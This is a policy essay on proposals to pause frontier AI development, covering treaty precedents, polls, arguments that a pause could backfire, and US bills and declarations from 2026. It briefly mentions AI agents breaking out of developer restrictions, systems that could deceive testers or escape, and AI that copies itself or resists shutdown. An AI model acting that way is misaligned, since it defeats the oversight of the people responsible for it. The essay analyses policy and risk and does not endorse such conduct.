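The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a better example. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty worked partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It also offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries without nuclear weapons, many of which already had protection from a nuclear-armed ally. Inspectors could check whether these countries were diverting nuclear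 material to weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the two superpowers keep their weapons, and the world's stockpile continued to grow until the mid-1980s. An AI pause would have to bind the leading countries, so the treaty is a better model for keeping other countries from joining an AI race than for getting the United States and China to stop. The negotiations also took years and came after several countries had built the bomb, whereas campaigners want an AI treaty before anyone builds superintelligence.

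The Montreal Protocol did bind the leading producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. By the time countries signed it in 1987, scientists had found a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. The United States had already banned the chemicals in most aerosol cans in 1978, so acting first at home didn't prevent a later treaty. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries more time to comply, and later paid some of their costs.

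As in this case, the supply chain for AI is concentrated, and MIRI's draft also uses trade in chips to encourage countries to join. The closest substitute for general AI would be narrow AI tools, which might provide many of the medical and scientific benefits people want from it. But they wouldn't replace the military advantage that Trump and Bessent want to keep, whereas no country saw refrigerants as a way to gain global dominance.

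Scientists can detect violations of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air, but no similar measurement could reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising unexpectedly. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The nuclear freeze campaign, which the Freeze AI coalition takes as its model, attracted far more people than any AI protest has. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it, and Ronald Reagan won re-election easily the next year. Reagan never accepted a freeze, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The movement probably increased the pressure on him to negotiate, but the change of Soviet leadership in 1985 also mattered a great deal, and historians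 can't isolate the effect of the protests.

A nuclear freeze appealed to many Americans because both superpowers already had enough weapons to destroy each other. Reagan argued that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. An AI freeze today would lock in an American advantage, which should make Washington more willing to accept it and Beijing less willing. The nuclear campaigners also wanted to halt activities that the other side could often detect from a distance, such as test explosions and missile launches.

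### What the polls measure

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public is more willing to restrict AI than politicians are. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement and 73% favoured robust regulation. But Hardin's press release gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording of the questions. The wording is especially important because the institute sponsored the poll and also organised the campaign that the poll supported, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

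Team Human cites a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling organisation, as showing that 68% back "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence". These are two different policies, which the Sanders–Casar bill also combines. Team Human's campaign page doesn't give the sample size or question wording. If the pollsters asked about both policies in a single question, the result can't show how many people would support the pause without the ban. Respondents may also have had very different systems in mind when they heard "advanced AI".

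*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", so the concern isn't limited to Sanders's supporters. The poll was run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and has no connection to a pause campaign. AP-NORC normally draws its samples from a panel of randomly recruited households, which is a better method than polling online volunteers.

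The two results of 64% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and want only stricter safety tests, or more help for workers who lose their jobs. Superville and Tang report that Americans are also worried about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. A person with those concerns might prefer fewer data centres to a halt on frontier training.

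Sampling error is unlikely to change the result much, since the margin of error on 64% would be about three percentage points with a random sample of 1,000 people. The wording of the question could change it much more, especially if a pollster mentioned China. Polls in the early 1980s found large majorities in favour of a nuclear freeze, but support fell sharply when pollsters raised the possibility of Soviet cheating.

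The published figures from these three AI polls don't show how many Americans would accept a pause if China continued, how long they would support one that cost them money, or how many would change their vote over a pause. All three polls cover only the United States, so they can't show whether people in China want a pause or whether their government would listen.

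## Whether a pause would make things worse

Some critics think that even if governments agreed to a pause and everyone kept it, the world would be worse off than if AI companies had carried on. Many of their arguments come from a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. In her contribution, *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would weaken safety research and make later progress more sudden. She also cited another participant, Matthew Barnett, on the risk of enforcement of a long pause leading to tyranny.

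Campaigners accept some of the arguments that a pause would make things worse. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* discusses thirteen ways a pause could fail and proposes changes to the pause's design to address several of them.

### A jump when the pause ends

An overhang is a stock of chips, data or methods that builds up while nobody may use it to train frontier models. Once the pause ends, companies could use all of it at once. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps, because people would have little time to notice and correct problems in a new model.

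Companies also buy more chips every year, so the compute available for a single run can grow much faster than the chips improve. Suppose this compute triples every year and governments stop frontier training for two years. The table shows the largest legal run as a multiple of the last one before the pause.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2, when the pause ends | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
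| No pause | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Pause, then no limit | 1 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Pause, then a limit that triples every six months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Pause with compute growth held to 1.2-fold a year, then no limit | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 13 |

If governments lifted the pause all at once, the first training run afterward could use nine times as much compute as the last one before it. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, that increase would equal about eight months of recent progress. If researchers had also kept improving their methods at the usual rate during the pause, the jump would equal about 21 months of progress.

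The resulting model would be no more capable than the one companies would have built by then without a pause, but the pause wouldn't have delayed it either. People would have had two years without stronger models, which might help legislators catch up, but they would have missed the chance to learn from the intermediate models.

A gradual restart would delay the ninefold run by a year, to year 3. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the legal limit would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold until it caught up. Belrose makes this point about any phase-out, and doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

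Limiting chips works better. If compute had grown only 1.2-fold a year during the pause, the first run afterwards would be 1.4 times larger than the last, and companies would reach the ninefold run about 20 months later than without a pause. PauseAI supports pausing "relevant compute improvements" for this reason. But at Belrose's rate, better chips would add only about a 1.7-fold gain over the two years, so freezing chip designs would still leave a roughly fivefold jump. Governments would also have to limit how many chips companies bought, as MIRI's draft agreement allows.

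Companies might buy fewer chips during a pause even if nothing required them to. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that short-run AI progress depends on investment, and that a pause would probably frighten investors and cause an "AI winter". If so, only the 1.7-fold hardware gain would remain, and the overhang would be small. A critic can't easily claim both that a pause would make investment collapse and that it would leave a huge stock of new chips.

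Some readers of MIRI's 2025 report supported a managed slowdown, preferring a smooth rise in capabilities to a 30-year halt followed by a rapid rise. Defenders of the halt replied that an authority strong enough to stop AI could also restart it slowly. That is a good reply if the authority is still in charge when the halt ends. Supporters of the slowdown said that agreements like MIRI's often broke down in their war games, and a pause that collapsed would have no gradual restart.

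Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that limits training while chip stocks keep growing, but a much weaker one if the pause limits chip stocks too. Even then, better algorithms could build up unused during the pause.

### Safety research without stronger models

Researchers usually make a complicated system safe by testing it, finding what goes wrong and trying again. Belrose argued that a pause in 2023 would have limited them to testing models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align "pretty well". She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to study and worked mostly on theory and small experiments. She thought that work achieved very little, and said that MIRI, which led much of it, had since admitted failure.

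This history suggests that alignment researchers need capable models, but not that they would run out of useful work if the best model stayed the same for two years. Researchers in 2019 had nothing like ChatGPT, while a pause starting now would leave today's researchers with agents that have already broken out of their developers' restrictions. Belrose's objection has weakened as the models researchers could still use during a pause have improved.

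The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make AI risk a serious subject, makes a newer version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects safety research to speed up once developers have built AGI but not yet released it, because researchers could study the real system in a controlled setting and use it to help with their work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. He therefore suggests a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

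His conclusion depends on an assumed order of these phases, which no one has measured. It also requires the finished system to be safe to study. A system that could deceive its testers or escape might do damage during the pause, before anyone had made it safe.

The exchange over MIRI's report centered on the same disagreement. Critics of a full halt said that alignment researchers need more than time, since they also benefit from smarter AI assistants, plenty of compute and stronger models to experiment on. They thought a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment research. One reply was that researchers who needed more compute could apply to the international authority for it. MIRI's defenders also tended to think that an AI able to do the hardest alignment work would already be too dangerous to trust.

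According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Bernie Sanders in September 2026 with the question "Pause to do what?" and argued that halting AI could make a takeover more likely. The question deserves a specific answer, because a pause achieves little if nobody does useful safety work during it.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in November that he wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, during which companies would make their existing models more reliable, close security holes and help repair critical infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, has a narrower goal. He thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets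 from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, leaving the companies unable to slow down if it started to misbehave.

People could check whether companies had done most of these things. But better security doesn't solve alignment. Christiano thinks no current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution as they improve. If that is the only realistic way to solve alignment, a long pause could prevent it from being solved. If alignment research stalled even with approved training runs, PauseAI would fall back on technologies that make people more intelligent. That could take decades, so it is a poor answer for anyone who wanted a short pause.

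The evidence so far supports keeping strong models available to safety researchers. It doesn't show whether they need models stronger than today's, and testing that would require training a stronger model.

### Lives and growth lost to delay

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 124 million over a two-year pause. He argues that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

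In his simplest calculation, people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it had a probability x of killing everyone, the average person could expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

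Bostrom's argument compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, so it is an argument against a permanent ban. When he adds the option of waiting for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Waiting makes little sense if safety research isn't progressing, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is progressing very fast.

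A two-year pause can be worthwhile under these assumptions. In Bostrom's model, one in 40 people dies each year, so about 5% of people alive today would die before the pause ended. Leaving out discounting and quality of life, a pause that began with a 20% risk of extinction would still increase life expectancy if it cut the risk to below about 16%.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one in 40 people die each year, which is about 200 million deaths, more than three times the number implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. At the actual death rate, the pause would only have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 19% to be worthwhile. A supporter of a short pause could therefore accept most of Bostrom's argument and disagree with him only about how much researchers would achieve in two years.

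In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied in the paper's LessWrong discussion that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that this approach leaves out future generations, whom many people care about. He also thinks few people would accept a substantial risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

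Haggstrom's best point is that an AI company would be risking everyone's life without their consent, whereas a heart patient decides whether to risk surgery on their own body. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. A majority voting either way would therefore overrule people with a strong reason to disagree.

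Results from 2026 make the promised medical benefits more believable. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, some of which showed signs of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. In Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials.

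Most pause proposals would leave these systems in use. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to their existing models and would exempt narrow ones such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He also said that frontier companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none. A pause could free staff to work on healthcare, though companies might have them write business software instead.

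General models did the protein work, with some help from specialised ones, so exempting narrow AI wouldn't preserve whatever a stronger general model might have discovered. Some of the bottlenecks are outside AI, however. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* announced in September that a drug found with AI had entered its final stage of trials, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A pause on training wouldn't slow that trial, but it could delay the start of trials for drugs that nobody has discovered yet.

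Delay could also make people poorer. For example, if more capable AI would raise annual economic growth from 2% to 4%, postponing it by two years would leave the economy about 4% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom adds that a recession caused by a pause could make politics more hostile, as people fought over limited resources.

Delay would therefore do real harm, which is a strong argument against Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models and never replace them. The harm from a pause of a year or two is small compared with the extinction risks that many campaigners and some AI executives believe in. People who put those risks near zero would reasonably conclude that the harm from a pause is greater.

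### Governments and leading companies with more power

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Hendrycks on the November panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports. In 2023, Belrose made a similar objection to a global pause. She thought the worldwide institutions needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself.

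How much surveillance a pause needs depends mostly on how long it lasts. At first inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, but better chips and algorithms would eventually lead them to monitor researchers and ordinary homes. Hodak's description is an exaggeration for a two-year pause but could be accurate for one lasting several decades.

Critics of the argument that a pause would lead to tyranny replied in 2023 that people would almost certainly rather restart AI development than live in a police state. That seems likely in a democracy, where voters can remove the government. The reply is less reassuring where governments already monitor their citizens closely, or where officials could use powers created for AI inspections against political opponents.

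A pause could also give armed forces more power. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where the public would see less of it and developers might put more effort into destructive uses. A pause that also covered military projects would avoid this, but armed forces would probably resist that provision more than any other part of a treaty.

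The effect on companies would depend on where governments set the limit. If it were below the level of the best existing models, their owners could keep selling them while nobody else could legally train a competitor. If it were at the current frontier, weaker companies could catch up. PauseAI takes the second possibility seriously because some of those companies might care less about safety than today's leaders. It answers that companies that caught up couldn't build anything more dangerous until they could prove it safe. It also opposes putting all development in one organisation, at least until countries have stopped racing, because that would create a single point of failure.

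As MIRI's researchers argue, continuing AI development could concentrate power even more than a pause would, so a fair comparison has to include the risks of not pausing. Governments could reduce the danger from a pause by inspecting only large computing clusters and setting an end date for the inspectors' powers, but both measures would make a pause of several decades harder to enforce.

### Stopping too early

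Bostrom says that if governments paused before AI was dangerous enough, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse to do it again when it mattered. If the pause also became a culture war, as Belrose predicts, a second attempt would be even harder.

The right time to pause depends largely on when dangerous AI will arrive. Two researchers discussed this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who thinks it is too early to pause, gave a roughly 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. The episode's headline quotation, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," summarizes the case for waiting.

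Waiting for the public to understand the danger makes sense if people will learn about it gradually from events. But even Erdil's estimate gives about a one-in-five chance that the most important moment comes within roughly two years. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their estimates was not huge in practice, and that a sensible plan was urgent under either one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

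In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that waiting for human-level AI would also make stopping even harder for governments, because a pause would by then mean giving up much larger profits and military advantages. This is a difficulty for Bostrom's plan, which would have developers hurry towards AGI and then rely on their willingness to wait.

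PauseAI thinks the most likely failure is pausing too late. It notes that negotiating a treaty could take years and expects the industry to spend more on lobbying the longer campaigners wait. Hendrycks thinks the political opportunity has already arrived, because November's US midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI.

Whether one pause would make the next one harder is mostly guesswork. Commenters on *AI pause* compared a pause with the Covid pandemic, which may have left the public less willing to accept restrictions. One commenter doubted that people were less prepared than in 2020, and argued that the policy under discussion would have no large visible effect on most people. That seems right for a halt to new training runs if existing models stay in use, but a recession in the AI industry would be much more visible.

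The case for pausing early is stronger than the case for waiting if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, because governments can recover more easily from pausing too early than from pausing too late. If superintelligence is decades away, saving political support for later makes more sense.

### A pause that becomes permanent

The opposite worry is that governments would never end the pause. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could gradually become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever admitting it was permanent. wolajacy thinks restarting would be difficult once investors lost confidence, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate risk of extinction.

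Katja Grace, who supports stopping dangerous AI soon, thinks the risk of an extremely long halt is low (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters say, people in the future are unlikely to forget about it.

Some past pauses were temporary, and others were followed by a permanent shutdown. Biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within about two years. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and closed its last reactors in 2023. The biologists wanted to restart their own work and could agree on how to contain it. In Germany, a large movement had opposed nuclear power for decades,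 and the country had other ways to produce electricity.

AI partly resembles both cases. Rich companies and powerful governments would press for a restart, which makes an accidental permanent ban less likely. But many voters already distrust AI, so the chance of a permanent ban is higher than Grace's argument suggests. PauseAI wants to reduce that chance by stating the condition for a restart clearly and restricting only the largest general models, but a clear condition won't prevent a permanent ban if developers can't meet it.

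Legislators could instead make the pause expire after two or three years unless they voted to renew it. But a divided legislature might let it lapse while the models were still unsafe, so campaigners who think extinction is likely have good reason to oppose such a rule.

### What legislators might pass instead

Belrose distinguishes the pause that campaigners would design from the one governments are most likely to adopt. Holden Karnofsky made a related point in *We're not ready* (2023). He thought people were far from ready for models that could cause a catastrophe, but worried that calling for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one, with rules in some countries but not others.

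PauseAI agrees that a compromise could be worse than no pause. Its examples are a national pause that lets a more dangerous developer reach AGI first, and an international one that nobody enforces properly. Bostrom adds that rules could create paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks. He also warns that campaigning itself could make some activists violent, or lead AI companies to push out the employees who worry most about safety.

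PauseAI proposes to deal with bad compromises by being "consistent and clear" about what it wants. This is the least convincing of its answers, because campaigners don't control what happens to a bill after they have built support for it. They could protect themselves better by saying in advance which compromises they would oppose. An obvious one is a pause that stops training while companies keep stockpiling chips, since it could end with a ninefold jump and no extra time to prepare.

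## Smaller measures that pause groups support

Pause groups also back measures that would still let companies train more powerful models. Some would slow the companies down, and some would help governments stop them later. Others would make risky conduct more expensive or expose it.

| Measure | Some of its supporters | How it could lead to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on data centres | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Companies run short of compute |
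| Ban on training with copyrighted work | PauseAI | Companies run short of data |
| Chip tracking | PauseAI, MIRI, Team Human | Governments know where to send inspectors |
| Reports on large training runs | MIRI | Governments know which projects to stop |
| Off-switches | Future of Life Institute | Operators can shut down a dangerous system |
| Liability for developers | PauseAI, Future of Life Institute | Risky models stop being profitable |
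| Licences for training or release | PauseAI | A regulator can refuse them |
| Whistleblower protection | PauseAI, MIRI | Staff reveal the warning signs |
| Outside testing | Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen | Bad results give governments grounds to act |

### How the measures might work

In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI said a ban on training with copyrighted material would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. Copyright automatically covers almost all recent text, so a literal ban would remove most of the web from training data. If companies could buy licences instead, the richest could probably afford them. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, days after raising $13 billion. A ban would also mainly affect pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the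 recent progress, uses tasks and grading methods that companies can produce themselves.

Chip tracking and reporting would do more to prepare for a pause, because a government that already knew where the chips were could start one without spending months searching for them. But such measures are easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

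Congress has considered newer versions. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. That tracking could provide the trigger for a conditional pause. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned an AI "kill switch" bill, but senators didn't expect it or the Sanders and Hawley bills to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

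PauseAI wants developers to be liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Liability works well for accidents a company can afford to pay for, but not for the disasters that pause groups fear most. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it wouldn't release the model. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, and it would still expect to profit from the release. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence could block the release regardless of how much the company could pay.

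Whistleblowers and outside testers can supply evidence for any of the other measures. PauseAI's British branch hopes to bring out more facts through European law. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an event where Brando Benifei, an architect of the EU's AI Act, argued that the Act's code of practice could cover models that companies use only internally. PauseAI would like to help him achieve that. In the United States, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Audits could lead to a pause if the auditors found something alarming, but good results might make one harder to justify, even though current tests can't show that a model is safe.

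### The data centre moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their March 2026 bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Once enacted, it would pause all construction of AI data centres in the United States, including projects already under way, and all upgrades to existing ones. Companies could keep training models on every chip they had already installed.

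The U.S. Senate text covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or server racks able to draw at least 20 kilowatts each. An ordinary rack uses less than that, while a rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts. Connected sites under the same owner count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large campus into smaller buildings.

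A 20-megawatt site could train a model at PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If cooling and other equipment took half the power, the site could hold about 14,000 H100s, which would finish the run in about three weeks at 40% of their peak speed. The "at scale" test is therefore important, because the power limit alone would let companies build new sites of this size.

At first, the moratorium would do little to limit frontier training. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and the leading companies already have enough chips for runs of that size. They could also move chips from serving customers to training. The effect would grow as companies went without the new chips they would otherwise have installed. Judging by Ho and colleagues' estimates, the moratorium could eventually halve the speed of progress.

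The bill would work better alongside a pause on training, because it would limit the overhang when the pause ended. Sanders has proposed both, but in separate bills, so Congress could pass one without the other.

To keep companies from building abroad instead, the bill would make the Commerce Department block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale training, unless the receiving country had laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, mentions only "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the legal text defines the hardware as all semiconductors and products containing integrated circuits.

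Few countries, if any, could meet the export condition soon, because their laws would have to protect workers and the environment as well as ensure that AI was safe. American chipmakers would lose most of their foreign customers for AI hardware while their customers at home were barred from building data centres. Companies could still move training to chips already abroad, since renting them doesn't export any hardware. China would lose the Nvidia chips it can now buy with a licence, but could continue building data centres with its own chips. The bill would therefore make moving frontier training abroad much harder, but not impossible.

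To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that expressly declared it over and met a long list of conditions. Under these laws, the government would have to approve AI products as safe and effective before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job displacement. New data centres couldn't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and win local communities' consent.

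These conditions might never be met if they are read strictly, especially the one on jobs. But a later Congress could end the moratorium whenever it had the votes, so the conditions' main effect would be political. They also don't cover training or internal use, so Congress could satisfy every condition without limiting what companies build.

The bill would also require the Energy Department to publish quarterly figures on every AI data centre, including its energy and water use. Officials could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, though the bill sets no fines. The figures wouldn't include the number of chips, but a public list of sites and their power use would help any government that later wanted to verify a pause.

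Sanders's office said that more than 100 local communities had adopted data centre moratoriums by March 2026 and that 12 states were considering statewide ones. A local moratorium is more likely to move a data centre to the next county than to slow AI. It helps pause campaigners mostly by bringing in people worried about their electricity bills, which is where Irreplaceable plans to start building its movement.

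### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress for regulating frontier models: the SAFE AI Act, which is a House discussion draft, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Josh Hawley's older bill, S. 2938, would give the government much less power.

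| Bill | Who tests models | Power to stop a model | Power to slow development |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Only if the developer refuses to take part in testing | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release requires approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs |

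S. 2938 would make developers above its 10^26 threshold hand over whatever the government needed for testing, including a model's code, training data and parameters. Anyone who deployed a model without cooperating would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Energy*. But a developer that cooperated could apparently release its model even after terrible test results. The bill defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the company, so it wouldn't prevent internal use. It would contribute to a future pause mainly by requiring the Energy Department to send Congress recommendations within 360 days on licensing, monitoring computing hardware and even nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

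Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They took its core from a 269-page draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* praised that draft but called it a "visibility" bill, not a "control" bill. The draft relied on published safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and industry-wide whistleblower protections. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk to include the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Regulators could therefore act on dangers far smaller than extinction. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

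The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. In effect, it would put into law what the Trump administration has been doing since June. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the approval rule applies to release, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using an unapproved model to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what pause groups want. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before public release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grew or the "inputs" used to develop frontier models. Those inputs could presumably include compute, so regulators might use this power to impose some of the limits that Lifland and colleagues propose. They could also require enough human oversight to prohibit fully automated AI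 research. It is less clear whether they could set the permitted rate of capability growth at zero, which would amount to a pause.

Most of this would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. If researchers kept improving efficiency sixfold a year, training an equally good model would by then take about one-fifteenth of the compute it takes today. A bill signed in March 2027 would mostly apply from September 2028, close to the end of the period in which Kokotajlo thinks a very rapid takeoff is more likely than not. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but a gradual rise in capabilities might never qualify, because the sponsors intend these orders only for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

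How these powers were used would also depend on who controlled the regulator. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A president who opposed slowing AI could choose not to use a halting power, while another might use it against a company for political reasons.

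In September, before the late bills appeared, several groups that support stronger limits wrote to the Senate, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's action fund and Public Citizen. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They called this the minimum and didn't ask for a pause. The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three demands, but the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, reported praise for the July version from a "broad coalition", but a sponsor's collection of favourable comments is weak evidence of what pause groups thought.

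None of these national bills would satisfy PauseAI's charter, which requires international standards. They will also expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless lawmakers pass them first. Sponsors could reintroduce them in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control. The SAFE AI Act may have the broadest support, since it is the only one of the three newer bills with a formal Republican backer.

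### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 combines several of these smaller measures with a ban on superintelligence. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) says a coalition of religious, labour, conservative and progressive groups drafted the declaration's 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. By early December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

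PauseAI signed the declaration, which supports prohibiting superintelligence until the same conditions as in the 2025 statement are met. The declaration also calls for off-switches on powerful systems, independent safety standards, legal liability for developers, and review before the development of highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. Under its proposals, executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties.

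Another principle forbids designing AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist shutdown. The declaration sets no condition for lifting this ban, which makes it stricter than the ban on superintelligence. But the declaration doesn't call for a treaty or a general pause on frontier training, and it doesn't set a compute threshold. A company could keep training larger models if the models met the other conditions.

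Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including PauseAI, agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, so signing doesn't commit them to every detail. This helps explain how Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, could sign it too. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, added a statement listing eight policies it wants, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, but none of them on superintelligence. PauseAI gained allies for a broad set of limits, but it can't assume they would all support a pause.

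### Whether small steps help

Supporters of small steps argue that these steps provide the people, institutions and alliances that a pause would need. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators could later check whether companies had stopped training. Data centre campaigns bring in people who might never attend a protest about extinction. Even a failed bill can help by getting legislators to decide what they would regulate.

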